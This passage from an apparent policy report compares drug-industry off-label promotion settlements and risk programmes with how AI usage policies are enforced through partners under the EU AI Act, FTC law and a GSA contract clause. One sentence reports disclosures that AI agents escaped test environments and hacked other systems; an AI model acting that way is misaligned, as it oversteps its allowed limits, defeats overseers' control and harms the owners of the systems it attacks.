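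Under the False Claims Act, a court can award up to three times the public money lost, so a company whose promotion cost Medicare and Medicaid $200 million could owe $600 million. Abbott settled the government's civil claims for $800 million, on top of $700 million in the criminal case. The civil settlement covered a longer period than the criminal case, 1998 through 2008, and more uses, including depression, autism and psychiatric conditions in children. The civil claims remained allegations, except for the facts Abbott admitted.

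Abbott also signed a five-year corporate integrity agreement with the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In such an agreement the company accepts supervision, and the inspector general agrees not to exclude it from federal health programmes. Exclusion would stop Medicare and Medicaid from paying for the company's products. Abbott risked exclusion for a serious breach of the agreement and fines for lesser breaches.

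### Why exclusion is rare

As of 2018, Almashat and colleagues knew of no case in which the government had excluded a drug industry parent company. The most likely reason is that people on Medicare and Medicaid would lose coverage for all the company's drugs, including those it had promoted lawfully and those with no good substitute. Exclusion could also bankrupt the company before it had paid its settlement. A company that makes many important drugs therefore has less to fear from exclusion than a company that makes one or two minor ones.

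A company can reduce the risk further by having an affiliate plead guilty. In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty over OxyContin, while Purdue Pharma L.P. signed the integrity agreement and kept selling the drug.

### Penalties compared with sales

Eli Lilly's antipsychotic Zyprexa provides one test of whether the fines were large enough. *The effect of federal and state off-label marketing investigations on drug prescribing* (Wang, Studdert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the government accused Lilly of promoting Zyprexa off-label from September 1999 to 2005. Lilly agreed to pay $1.415 billion in the federal case and more than $290 million to states, about $1.7 billion in all. From 2008 to 2010, the years of these settlements, Zyprexa brought in $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion a year, so the total equaled about four months of sales. The states that sued separately received between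 $13 million and $45 million each, or one to four days of sales.

Johnson & Johnson's settlement over Risperdal, another antipsychotic, looks similar. The company paid about $2 billion in 2013 for violations involving Risperdal and other drugs. Risperdal's sales from 1994 through 2005 were $11.7 billion, almost six times as much.

These comparisons make the penalties look weaker than they were. Only the extra sales from off-label promotion count in the inequality, and doctors would have prescribed much of the Zyprexa and Risperdal anyway. Suppose Johnson & Johnson kept 80 cents of each extra dollar of Risperdal sales. If the company was certain to be caught, the promotion would have been profitable only if it generated more than $2.5 billion in extra sales, or 21% of sales over those 12 years. With a 50% chance of being caught, the threshold would have been about 11%.

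Risperdal may well have passed the lower threshold. Almashat and colleagues cite a Justice Department finding that 75% to 84% of its use in elderly patients in 2002 and 2003 was off-label. But elderly patients accounted for only part of its sales, and some doctors would have prescribed it to them without any promotion. The Seroquel study found that sales visits had only a small effect, which is a reason to doubt that promotion caused most of this use.

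Delay also weakens a penalty. Abbott didn't agree until 2012 to pay its $1.5 billion, or about $136 million for each year of the alleged Depakote promotion. At an assumed return of 8% a year, a dollar it earned in 1998 would have grown to almost three dollars by then.

Almashat and colleagues compare the whole industry's penalties from 1991 through 2017 with the profits of the 11 largest companies from 2003 through 2012. The penalties totaled $38.6 billion, or 5% of the $711 billion in profits. The two figures cover different companies and periods, and most of the penalties weren't for off-label promotion. The comparison shows that large companies could afford the penalties, but not whether breaking the law was profitable.

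### Repeat offenders

Thirty-seven drug companies reached more than one federal settlement between 1991 and 2017. Pfizer had 14, GlaxoSmithKline nine and BMS eight. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline each reached new settlements while still under earlier integrity agreements.

In 2004, Pfizer's subsidiary Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty over off-label promotion of Neurontin (gabapentin) and was fined $240 million, according to *Current Status of the New Antiepileptic Drugs in Chronic Pain*. In 2009, Pfizer agreed to what was then the largest health care fraud settlement in the Justice Department's history, which covered off-label promotion of the painkiller Bextra.

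This record is poor evidence that Pfizer ignored its first penalty. Much of the Neurontin promotion took place before Pfizer bought Warner-Lambert. Cases take years to settle, so a company under an integrity agreement can settle a case about something it did before signing. Large companies also sell more drugs, so they would have more settlements even if they broke the law no more often per drug.

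### Did doctors prescribe less off-label?

Wang and colleagues looked for a change in prescribing after the Zyprexa settlements. In insurance claims, they found 25,471 cases of adults starting the drug. In 10,457 of these, neither the patient's diagnoses nor their other prescriptions matched an approved use, so they counted the prescription as off-label. They compared states that had joined the federal case with states that had sued Lilly separately and states that had done neither.

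| States | Monthly change in new off-label users, July 2004 to December 2008 | Monthly change, February 2009 to January 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the federal case | −1.8% | +0.2% |
| Sued separately | −1.9% | −0.6% |
| Did neither | −1.0% | −1.4% |

The only statistically significant change was in the states that joined the federal case, where off-label use stopped falling. Approved use also went from a slight decline to a slight increase in those states, so the settlement probably didn't cause the change. The separate state settlements had no clear effect either.

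The researchers suggest that the fines may have been too small to stop Lilly's marketing, or that earlier promotion had already formed doctors' prescribing habits. In early 2009 the FDA also issued guidance that let companies give doctors journal articles about off-label uses, so companies could lawfully keep drawing doctors' attention to those uses.

The study is a weak test of deterrence because the alleged promotion ended in 2005, more than three years before the federal settlement. If Lilly had already stopped, there was no reason for prescribing to drop suddenly in January 2009. The patients also had commercial insurance, so the sample probably included few of the nursing home residents for whom dementia was the likely diagnosis. The results do suggest that a settlement doesn't quickly reverse prescribing habits.

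The evidence on Neurontin is no clearer. Wang and colleagues first say that an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, found a nationwide fall in off-label prescribing after the settlement, but later say it found no clear effect. Generic versions of the drug arrived at about the same time, which made the settlement's effect hard to isolate.

### Why did off-label settlements become rarer?

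Settlements over unlawful promotion, most of it off-label, fell sharply after 2013, according to Almashat and colleagues:

| Years | Settlements involving unlawful promotion | Penalties explicitly attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 29 | $3.4 billion |
| 2014–2015 | 20 | $519 million |
| 2016–2017 | 12 | $209 million |

Most announcements don't divide the penalty between violations. If the full amount of every settlement is counted, the total fell from $8.7 billion in 2012–2013 to $527 million in 2016–2017, and the average fell from about $300 million to $44 million. The 2012–2013 total was unusually high because GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson and Abbott accounted for about $6.7 billion of it. Without those three, the average for those years would have been about $77 million, still above the 2016–2017 average.

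Companies may have become more compliant. In January 2012, Justice Department officials said that the era of very large, company-wide off-label campaigns had already ended. But Almashat and colleagues knew of no evidence verifying an improvement, partly because the annual reports companies submit under integrity agreements aren't public. They noted that whistleblower lawsuits over health fraud rose from 235 a year in 2002–2009 to 451 a year in 2010–2017. Those figures cover hospitals, insurers and everyone else paid by HHS programmes, so they are weak evidence about off-label promotion.

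Another explanation is *United States v. Caronia*, a December 2012 appeals court ruling that overturned a sales representative's conviction. The court held that the government couldn't use misbranding law to prosecute drug companies or their representatives for speech promoting the lawful off-label use of an approved drug. Amarin, which makes the heart drug Vascepa, made a similar argument when it sued the FDA in 2015. A judge provisionally sided with the company, and in 2016 the FDA agreed to let it promote Vascepa for a use the agency had declined to approve.

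The FDA's promotion office didn't cite off-label promotion in any enforcement letter for four months after *Caronia*, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Off-Label Citations Disappear In Post-Caronia Enforcement Letters*. In previous years, a third to a half of its letters had done so. But at the rate GAO found for 2003 to 2007, the office would have sent only about three letters citing off-label promotion in four months, and industry lawyers thought it was too soon to draw a conclusion.

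Federal prosecutors said the *Caronia* ruling would have little impact on their investigations, according to the Pink Sheet's *Off-Label Prosecutions Hinge On Patient Benefit, Government Attorneys Say*. Their largest cases had involved misleading safety claims or payments to doctors, which are harder to defend as free speech. The timing also suggests that *Caronia* wasn't the only cause of the smaller payments. Whistleblower cases take about five years, so many that would have settled in 2014 began well before the ruling. It could still have contributed by weakening the government's position in pending negotiations.

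The ruling appears to have had a lasting effect on enforcement. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) reports that the government has pursued off-label cases more cautiously in recent years because free-speech rulings have made them riskier.

Prosecutors also shifted their focus from off-label promotion to illegal payments, according to the Pink Sheet's *DOJ Casting Wider Net In Pharma Kickback Probes*. In 2016 and 2017, more federal settlements involved kickbacks than any other violation. *Caronia* may have encouraged this shift, since a company can't easily defend a payment to a doctor as speech. Kickback cases have continued. In September 2026, Claims Journal's *Drug Maker Paying $32M to Resolve Kickbacks Law Violations in California* reported a settlement with a company accused of covering Medicare patients' share of the cost to encourage purchases of its drug.

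The government still pursues health fraud in general. In the 2025 fiscal year, it recovered a record sum under the False Claims Act, including more than $5.7 billion from health care, and whistleblowers filed 1,297 new cases, the third annual increase in a row (Reed Smith's *DOJ reports in excess of $6.8 billion in False Claims Act recoveries*). An unusually large number of cases under the Act also went to trial that year, and off-label promotion was among the issues, according to the law firm White & Case.

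Legal risk and changed priorities are therefore better-supported explanations than improved compliance, although compliance may have improved too. The number of settlements can't show whether it did, because that number depends on what prosecutors choose to pursue as well as on what companies do.

### Orders that reach partners

An order against an originator doesn't automatically bind its partner. In the Abilify case, the government therefore had Otsuka sign its own integrity agreement instead of relying on the one with BMS.

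Purdue's 2007 settlement with the states instead relied on the people promoting OxyContin to report suspected abuse. The Massachusetts Superior Court's *Consent Judgment* required Purdue's employees and "all contract or third-party sales representatives" it retained to promote the drug to report signs that a doctor's patients were abusing or reselling it, such as queues outside the office, many cash payments or prescriptions written in a car. Purdue had to train them before they could promote OxyContin, investigate their reports and, where appropriate, stop visiting the doctor.

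The wording came too late to cover Abbott, which had stopped promoting OxyContin in 2002. It also left some doubt whether a co-promotion partner's employees would count as representatives "retained by" Purdue. Purdue's federal agreement, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement*, was clearer. It covered contractors, agents and "other persons" who sold or promoted drugs on Purdue's behalf, unless they were likely to work 160 hours a year or less. Both documents made Purdue responsible for these people but gave the government no direct claim against a partner that ignored the rules.

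The orders also tried to change how companies paid their salespeople:

| Order | Pay | Checks on sales staff | Duties of senior management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue's judgment with the states, 2007 | Not based exclusively on OxyContin sales; no bonus for sales through doctors on the "do not call" list | Reviews must consider whether staff warn doctors about abuse | Annual statistics to the state for three years |
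| Purdue's federal integrity agreement, 2007 | Incentives must not encourage improper promotion | A database of doctors' medical questions, including which representative referred them | Compliance officer reports to the board at least quarterly |
| Abbott's Depakote settlement, 2012 | No pay for off-label sales | Abbott must report probable violations to the probation office | Chief executive certifies the reporting; board reviews the compliance programme |

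Purdue could have met the state rule on pay by basing 95% of a bonus on sales and 5% on something else. Abbott's ban was stricter, but a company that knows only how much of a drug a doctor prescribes can't easily exclude off-label prescriptions when it calculates a representative's bonus.

The database was more promising. Janssen's contract also sent doctors' medical questions to the originator, but Purdue had to record who had referred each question. If doctors visited by one representative kept asking about the same off-label use, that would suggest the representative was raising it.

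Certification makes it harder for senior managers to claim nobody told them about a problem. Purdue's compliance officer wasn't allowed to report to its chief lawyer or finance chief, which gave the officer some independence from the people who defended the company or tracked its sales.

Purdue broke the law again despite all this. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to federal crimes and admitted that, in the decade after the 2007 judgment, it had continued marketing opioids to more than 100 health care providers it had good reason to believe were diverting them. Purdue's detection programme was supposed to identify these providers, but Purdue ran the programme itself and earned money from the providers' prescriptions.

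### Making every link enrol

Regulators can also restrict a drug before anyone misuses it. *Development of Federally Mandated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (Pergolizzi, Gharibo and colleagues, 2013) explains that a 2007 law let the FDA require manufacturers to run a safety programme for a risky drug. The strictest programmes cover everyone from the distributor to the patient.

One restricted distribution program covers fast-acting fentanyl, an opioid taken as a lozenge, tablet or spray. The FDA approved it only for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients whose bodies are already used to opioids. Even a small dose can stop the breathing of someone who isn't used to them.

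From March 2012, doctors and pharmacists had to complete training and enrol before prescribing or dispensing the drug. Patients had to enrol and sign an agreement, and distributors could supply only enrolled pharmacies. The manufacturers ran the programme jointly, reported on it to the FDA and could suspend or remove a doctor who broke the rules.

In *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2019, Rollman, Heyward and colleagues examined how this worked. They obtained 4,877 pages of FDA documents through a freedom-of-information request, including the manufacturers' reports on the first five years. After a year, 87% of the prescribers surveyed knew that patients without opioid tolerance must not take the drug. But an analysis of insurance claims submitted after four years found that 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51%, lacked that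 tolerance. A year later, the share ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product.

The manufacturers' own compliance checks, which relied on sources such as call-centre reports and programme records, had found no such prescriptions. The manufacturers reported removing no prescribers. The insurance data showed thousands of apparent violations, but the FDA didn't ask for it until August 2015, more than three years after the programme began.

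The FDA had also weakened one of the controls. The original form required a doctor to state, "My patient is opioid tolerant." After manufacturers and doctors complained that the requirements restricted medical judgement, the FDA changed this to a statement that the doctor understood what opioid tolerance meant. A doctor could sign the new form truthfully and still prescribe the drug to a patient who was not opioid tolerant. An AI developer would create the same gap if it asked customers to confirm that they had read its usage policy but not to say how they planned to use the model.

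The JAMA study can't show whether the programme helped, because it has no figures from before 2012. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) covers the earlier period, using Medicare claims from 2010 through 2014. Prescriptions fell by 27% when the programme started, but began to rise again about a year later and eventually returned to their earlier level. The improvement in patient selection lasted longer. Before the programme, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known opioid tolerance. That share fell by about a fifth at the start and continued to decline.

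The two studies' percentages differ partly because they measured tolerance differently. To count a patient as tolerant, the manufacturers' analysis required at least seven continuous days of opioids immediately before the fentanyl prescription. Fleischman and colleagues counted patients as lacking tolerance only if their average opioid dose was too low in every period the study checked, from one week to 90 days. Both methods could miss opioids that didn't appear in the insurance records, and the FDA asked the manufacturers to validate their method. Still, the programme seems to have reduced the most dangerous prescribing, though it was far from stopping it.

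The programme didn't clearly shift use towards cancer patients. When it began, prescriptions fell by about the same percentage for people with and without cancer. People without cancer received 72% of the prescriptions in the Medicare study, and their share didn't change significantly. Over five years, the FDA never asked the manufacturers for a claims analysis of how many patients had cancer.

Manufacturers could still profit from prescriptions for people without cancer. Insys sold a fentanyl spray covered by the programme. In 2016 and 2017, federal prosecutors charged its founder and several executives with bribing doctors to prescribe the spray, mostly to patients without cancer. Scott Gottlieb, then head of the FDA, announced tougher rules for the programme in *Statement from FDA Commissioner to Strengthen Requirements*.

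The American programme for thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, checks each prescription instead of relying on enrolment. A woman who could become pregnant must have a negative pregnancy test before her doctor can obtain an authorisation number. The pharmacy must confirm the authorisation before dispensing the drug, and can supply no more than four weeks' worth at a time. The fentanyl programme could similarly have required pharmacies to confirm the patient's recent opioid prescriptions each time they dispensed the drug.

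But even thalidomide's controls prevent only the harm they test for. A pregnancy test can't show whether a sales representative recommended the drug for an unapproved use. In 2017 its manufacturer, Celgene, paid $280 million to settle allegations that it had promoted thalidomide and a related drug for unapproved cancer treatments.

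## Which laws support AI usage policies, and which override them?

Breaking an AI developer's usage policy isn't in itself an offence in the United States or the European Union, and most laws affect these policies only indirectly. Some laws require developers to publish their policies or punish developers who misrepresent them. The US government's purchasing terms can override a policy.

### Laws that require a usage policy

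Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build the models into their own products. Both sets of documents must include the model's "acceptable use policies" (Annexes XI and XII). These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to document models they released before then. Open-source models are exempt unless they are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

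An application builder in Europe therefore can't easily claim that it never saw the developer's rules. But Article 53 doesn't specify what those rules must prohibit, and it doesn't require the builder to follow them.

California has had a similar requirement since January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Developers of the most advanced models must publish each new model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on use when they release it. A restriction waived for one customer is still generally applicable, so the public wouldn't necessarily learn about the waiver.

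EU law goes further for uses that the AI Act bans. Article 5 prohibits, for example, using only a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against banned uses and exclude those uses in their terms. A police force that breaks such a term also breaks the law, so the developer doesn't have to enforce the term alone.

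### Who is liable when a customer changes the purpose?

The Act allows other sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, but classes them as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it under its own name, must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. If a company builds a hiring tool on Claude, that company is the tool's provider, and Anthropic only supplies the model and its documentation.

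Article 25 deals with customers who change a system's purpose. If an employer subscribes to a general writing assistant and starts using it to rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The assistant's original provider is no longer responsible for that use, but it normally has to give the employer information and technical access. The original provider doesn't have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

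A ban on high-risk uses can therefore protect the original provider even if the provider never enforces it. Article 25 gives the provider a good reason to write the ban but much less reason to look for customers who break it.

The provider can't rely on a ban that its own salespeople contradict, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional and sales materials. US drug law similarly counts a company's brochures as labelling. A reseller that marketed another company's general assistant as a hiring tool would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, which is the closest the Act comes to penalising off-label promotion.

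Article 26 can also give a private rule legal force, because organisations that use a high-risk system must follow its provider's instructions. If the instructions for a hiring tool require a person to review every rejection, an employer that skips the review breaks the law. The company that sells the tool writes these instructions, so a rule in the model developer's usage policy gains this force only if the seller copies it into them, which a flow-down term could require.

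None of this helps with military customers, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### When the EU rules apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on new dates. The duties would start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The employer in the example would then have another year before it must meet a provider's duties. The delay doesn't cover the banned uses or the documentation duties for general-purpose models.

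The Commission's powers over those models did begin on 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web, it can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce dangers from the model's use, so it could ask Anthropic how it deals with dangerous misuse on Amazon Bedrock. The Commission has less power over AWS, which doesn't become a model's provider just by hosting it.

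The first investigations may concern the developers' own conduct. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

### Promises the FTC can enforce

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that breaks its promises, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive.

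Suppose a developer advertises that nobody may use its model for facial recognition, but privately allows a large client to do so. If customers chose the model partly because of that claim, the FTC could treat it as deceptive. The FTC's case would be much weaker if the published policy warned that the developer makes exceptions, as Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's policies do.

The FTC's case against Facebook shows how this could apply to distribution partners. Facebook let outside developers build apps that collected its users' data, and required the developers to accept its policies. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook hadn't screened the developers beforehand and had enforced its policies inconsistently, often depending on whether it benefited financially from the developer. An AI developer that suspended small customers but tolerated the same violation by a major partner could face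 a similar accusation.

Facebook paid $5 billion for breaking a 2012 settlement with the FTC that required it to run a reasonable privacy programme, and for other conduct such as misleading users about their privacy settings. A company without an earlier order usually faces an order for its first deceptive claim rather than a large fine. The penalty *F* in the inequality may therefore be small until the developer breaks an order.

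Deception law also depends on what a company promises. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend a customer that breaks the policy, but they don't promise the public that it will suspend every customer that does. In response to the Facebook case, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less about enforcement, which would reduce its legal risk without preventing any misuse.

A partner's own statements create the same risk. AWS publicly describes automated checks for breaches of model developers' policies. If AWS stopped running them but left the description in place, the FTC could pursue it without relying on AWS's contract with Anthropic. Ignoring one violation the checks had found would probably not be enough for an FTC case.

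In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. Subpoenas aren't findings of wrongdoing, and these reports don't suggest that the agency is looking at how the companies enforce their policies through partners.

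California's SB 53 contains a narrower rule against broken promises. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Because the rule covers the risk framework, a developer probably wouldn't violate it by misrepresenting how it enforces its ban on predictive policing.

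### Laws that apply to cloud platforms

Some US rules put duties on companies that supply computing, regardless of their contracts with AI developers. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to export advanced AI chips for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A data centre operator that wants such chips therefore has to know who its large customers are.

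The Commerce Department proposed a broader identity check in January 2024 that would require US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The proposal carried out a 2021 presidential order against malicious cyber activity. The department had not finalized it by the start of 2026.

Identity checks would make it harder for a suspended customer to return under another name. They could also help with unauthorised resellers, most of which don't clearly identify their operators. But the checks wouldn't show how a customer uses a model, so a police force using Claude for predictive policing would still pass them.

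### Does any law pay AI whistleblowers?

SB 53 is unlikely to protect an integrator's employee who reports that a client is breaking a developer's policy. It covers people whose job at a developer of the most advanced models is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Surveillance that a policy prohibits would rarely meet that definition.

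Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. A whistleblower who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees, but the law provides no reward.

Whistleblower protection is wider in Europe. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and the directive also covers contractors and suppliers' staff. An integrator's employee could therefore report a banned use or an unlawful high-risk use and be protected. The directive doesn't provide for financial rewards.

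No law pays people specifically for reporting misuse of an AI model, but two general US laws could apply in some cases. Under one, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties when their information leads to sanctions above $1 million. An employee might qualify by showing that an AI company had misled investors about how it enforced its policy. The other, the False Claims Act, could apply if an integrator billed a federal agency while knowingly breaking an important term of the agency's contract. But that term would usually be the government's own rule, which may conflict with the developer's policy.

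### "Any lawful Government purpose"

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for US federal agencies, came close to overriding usage policies altogether in March 2026, when it released a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the release came shortly after the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

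The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the discretionary policies of the contractor or its AI supplier. The clause prevailed over any conflicting terms from the supplier.

GSA specified that the ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. A developer might have had to remove a filter that blocked surveillance requests, but could have kept a model that had learned to refuse them. It would often be hard to tell whether the filter or the model had caused a refusal.

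GSA dropped both provisions from its second draft in June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The new licence, quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order and covered only the model's commercially available features.

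In late September, GSA issued the final clause as a "class deviation", which makes it policy without a formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reported that contracting officers could also add it to existing contracts. The clause still prevails over conflicting terms of service, including those a customer accepts by clicking, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

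| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes and scope of work in the contract or order | No reported return to the March wording |
| Refusals based on a supplier's discretionary policies | Prohibited | Ban removed | No reported return of the ban |
| Conflict with commercial terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |
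| Contractor's duty regarding AI suppliers | Answers for their compliance with the whole clause | Due diligence, with separate terms for four types of supplier | "Best efforts" to vet subcontractors |

Neither Will nor Wiley lists the broad licence or the ban on refusals among the final changes. GSA therefore appears to have stopped short of the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses".

The narrower licence could still override a usage policy. Suppose an agency orders software to predict which travellers will commit crimes, and an integrator agrees to build it on Claude. Accepting the order brings that purpose within the scope of work, so a licence on the June terms would cover it. If Anthropic's policy prohibits the use, the agency could argue that the clause prevails.

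But a contract between the integrator and the agency can't normally take away the rights of a developer that didn't agree to it. Anthropic could still suspend the integrator under its own terms, and the integrator then couldn't deliver what it had sold. The clause is much stronger if the developer has accepted it, either by selling directly to the agency or by signing on as a subcontractor.

### How the clause affects resellers

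The March draft would have put small resellers in a difficult position. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for its AI supplier's compliance with the whole clause, even though it had accepted the supplier's standard terms online and couldn't negotiate them.

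The June draft didn't fully solve this problem. Pullin and colleagues noted that some AI suppliers had no contract with the government and might not know they were supporting a federal project. In August, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) made a similar objection. Most of the coalition's members integrate or use AI models and can't control how the underlying model works.

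Under the final clause, the main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the requirements. It must pass them on only to subcontractors that handle government data and develop, deploy or operate the model. The definition of a subcontractor includes distributors. The main contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours. If an agency cancels an order because the contractor broke the rules, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the order's value, Will reported.

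The focus on data follows an argument Nvidia made to GSA over the summer: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This focus could produce odd results on cloud platforms. On Bedrock, AWS would handle the government's data, so Anthropic might not count as a subcontractor. If Anthropic ran the same model for the same agency through Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic would handle the data, so the clause would probably apply.

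The clause also makes monitoring harder. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, which allowed people to read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. Limits on human access remained in June. The final version lets cloud hosts and security providers access government data only as needed to perform the contract, which may not include checking whether an agency is following a developer's usage policy.

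Even a description of how an agency uses a model may be sensitive. The final clause defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used the AI and that either reveals how the government works or supports conclusions about its non-public activities. According to Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, the definition resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had proposed for deciding which data to protect. An integrator could cite this definition to justify not telling a developer what a client is doing. Anthropic's experience with Palantir suggests that integrators were already reluctant to share this information.

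GSA has a legitimate reason for these limits, since an intelligence service could learn a great deal from an agency's prompts and a supplier could use them to sell the agency more services. But a developer could receive the category of a suspected violation without seeing the prompts, as OpenAI does under Private Safety Processing. The clause would support usage policies better if it expressly allowed that.

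Palantir, an integrator, also objected to the rule and had asked GSA to withdraw it, Will reported. The government keeps the right to stop using a model at any time and to test it for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could interpret that phrase to suit their politics. A developer might then hesitate to train a model to refuse a lawful but controversial request. The appeals court ruling against Anthropic could add to that caution. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

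The clause hasn't driven Anthropic out of the civilian market. On 27 October, eight days after the clause took effect, GSA expanded its purchasing agreement with the company. Agencies can get 40% off Claude's usage charges with no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). Anthropic evidently found the government's terms acceptable overall, but the expansion doesn't show whether the company gave up any of its usage restrictions.

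### When the use is legal but the developer prohibits it

Suppose an American integrator builds a predictive policing system on Claude for a city police force, knowing that Anthropic's policy prohibits it. If the state allows such systems, none of these laws directly requires the integrator to stop. The AI Act doesn't apply to a system used only in the United States, and export controls and identity checks don't cover this use.

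The FTC could act if the integrator misled its customers, for example by advertising that all its products complied with Anthropic's policy. An integrator that made no such claim would avoid that risk. If the customer were a federal agency instead of a city, GSA's clause might favour the integrator over Anthropic.

In the EU, the same system would be banned or classified as high-risk, depending on how it made its predictions. A regulator could eventually punish the integrator, but for breaking the AI Act rather than Anthropic's policy. If a use is legal, Article 26 comes closest to enforcing a private rule, but it applies only when the rule appears in a high-risk system's instructions. Otherwise Anthropic has to rely on its contract and its ability to cut off access.

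## Where does the comparison with drugs break down?

A partner that promotes a drug off-label breaks a limit that the FDA approved after reviewing clinical trials. An AI usage policy is harder to enforce through partners because the developer wrote it and can rewrite it. In other respects enforcement is easier for AI, because a pill works the same way no matter who takes it, while a developer can train a model to refuse a request and can stop serving a customer.

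### Who writes the rules?

Unlike a drug company's promotion partner, an AI developer's partners and customers can get a new use approved just by asking, if the developer agrees.

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses outright. OpenAI then removed those words in an unannounced rewrite, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The new version still prohibited developing weapons and injuring people. OpenAI said it wanted to make the policy clearer and to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In its changelog, OpenAI mentioned only clarity and more specific guidance for each service.

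Two critics pointed out to The Intercept that Microsoft, which resold OpenAI's software, was a major defence contractor. Microsoft therefore stood to gain from a looser rule, although the article contains no evidence that it asked for one. The old ban may have had little effect, since OpenAI had declined in 2023 to say whether it would enforce the ban.

OpenAI's policy still prohibits developing, buying or using weapons, but OpenAI can grant exceptions, including for national security work. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI doesn't rule out offensive military operations or help with choosing targets, though it promises to examine targeting systems more closely. It won't support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgement, or attempts to evade the law or official oversight. People can exercise that judgement by deciding in advance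 what type of target a system may attack, where and for how long, without approving every action. In less than three years, OpenAI went from prohibiting all military use to considering offensive operations case by case.

These approvals resemble a drug label more than the general policy does. Each covers a particular partner, use and set of conditions, so OpenAI can compare what the partner does with what it approved, but outsiders can't. In Britain, rival drug companies could bring most of the off-label complaints because they knew which uses the regulator had approved. OpenAI expects its decisions to build up like case law, but has committed to sharing those precedents only within the company.

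Some governments do set some of the rules. Klyman notes that Chinese guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, including the subversion of state power. OpenAI's ban on predicting crime solely from someone's traits or profile closely matches a ban in the EU's AI Act, so dropping it from OpenAI's policy wouldn't make the practice legal in Europe. With most other rules, a partner that objects can try to change the rule instead of obeying it.

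### No doctor in between

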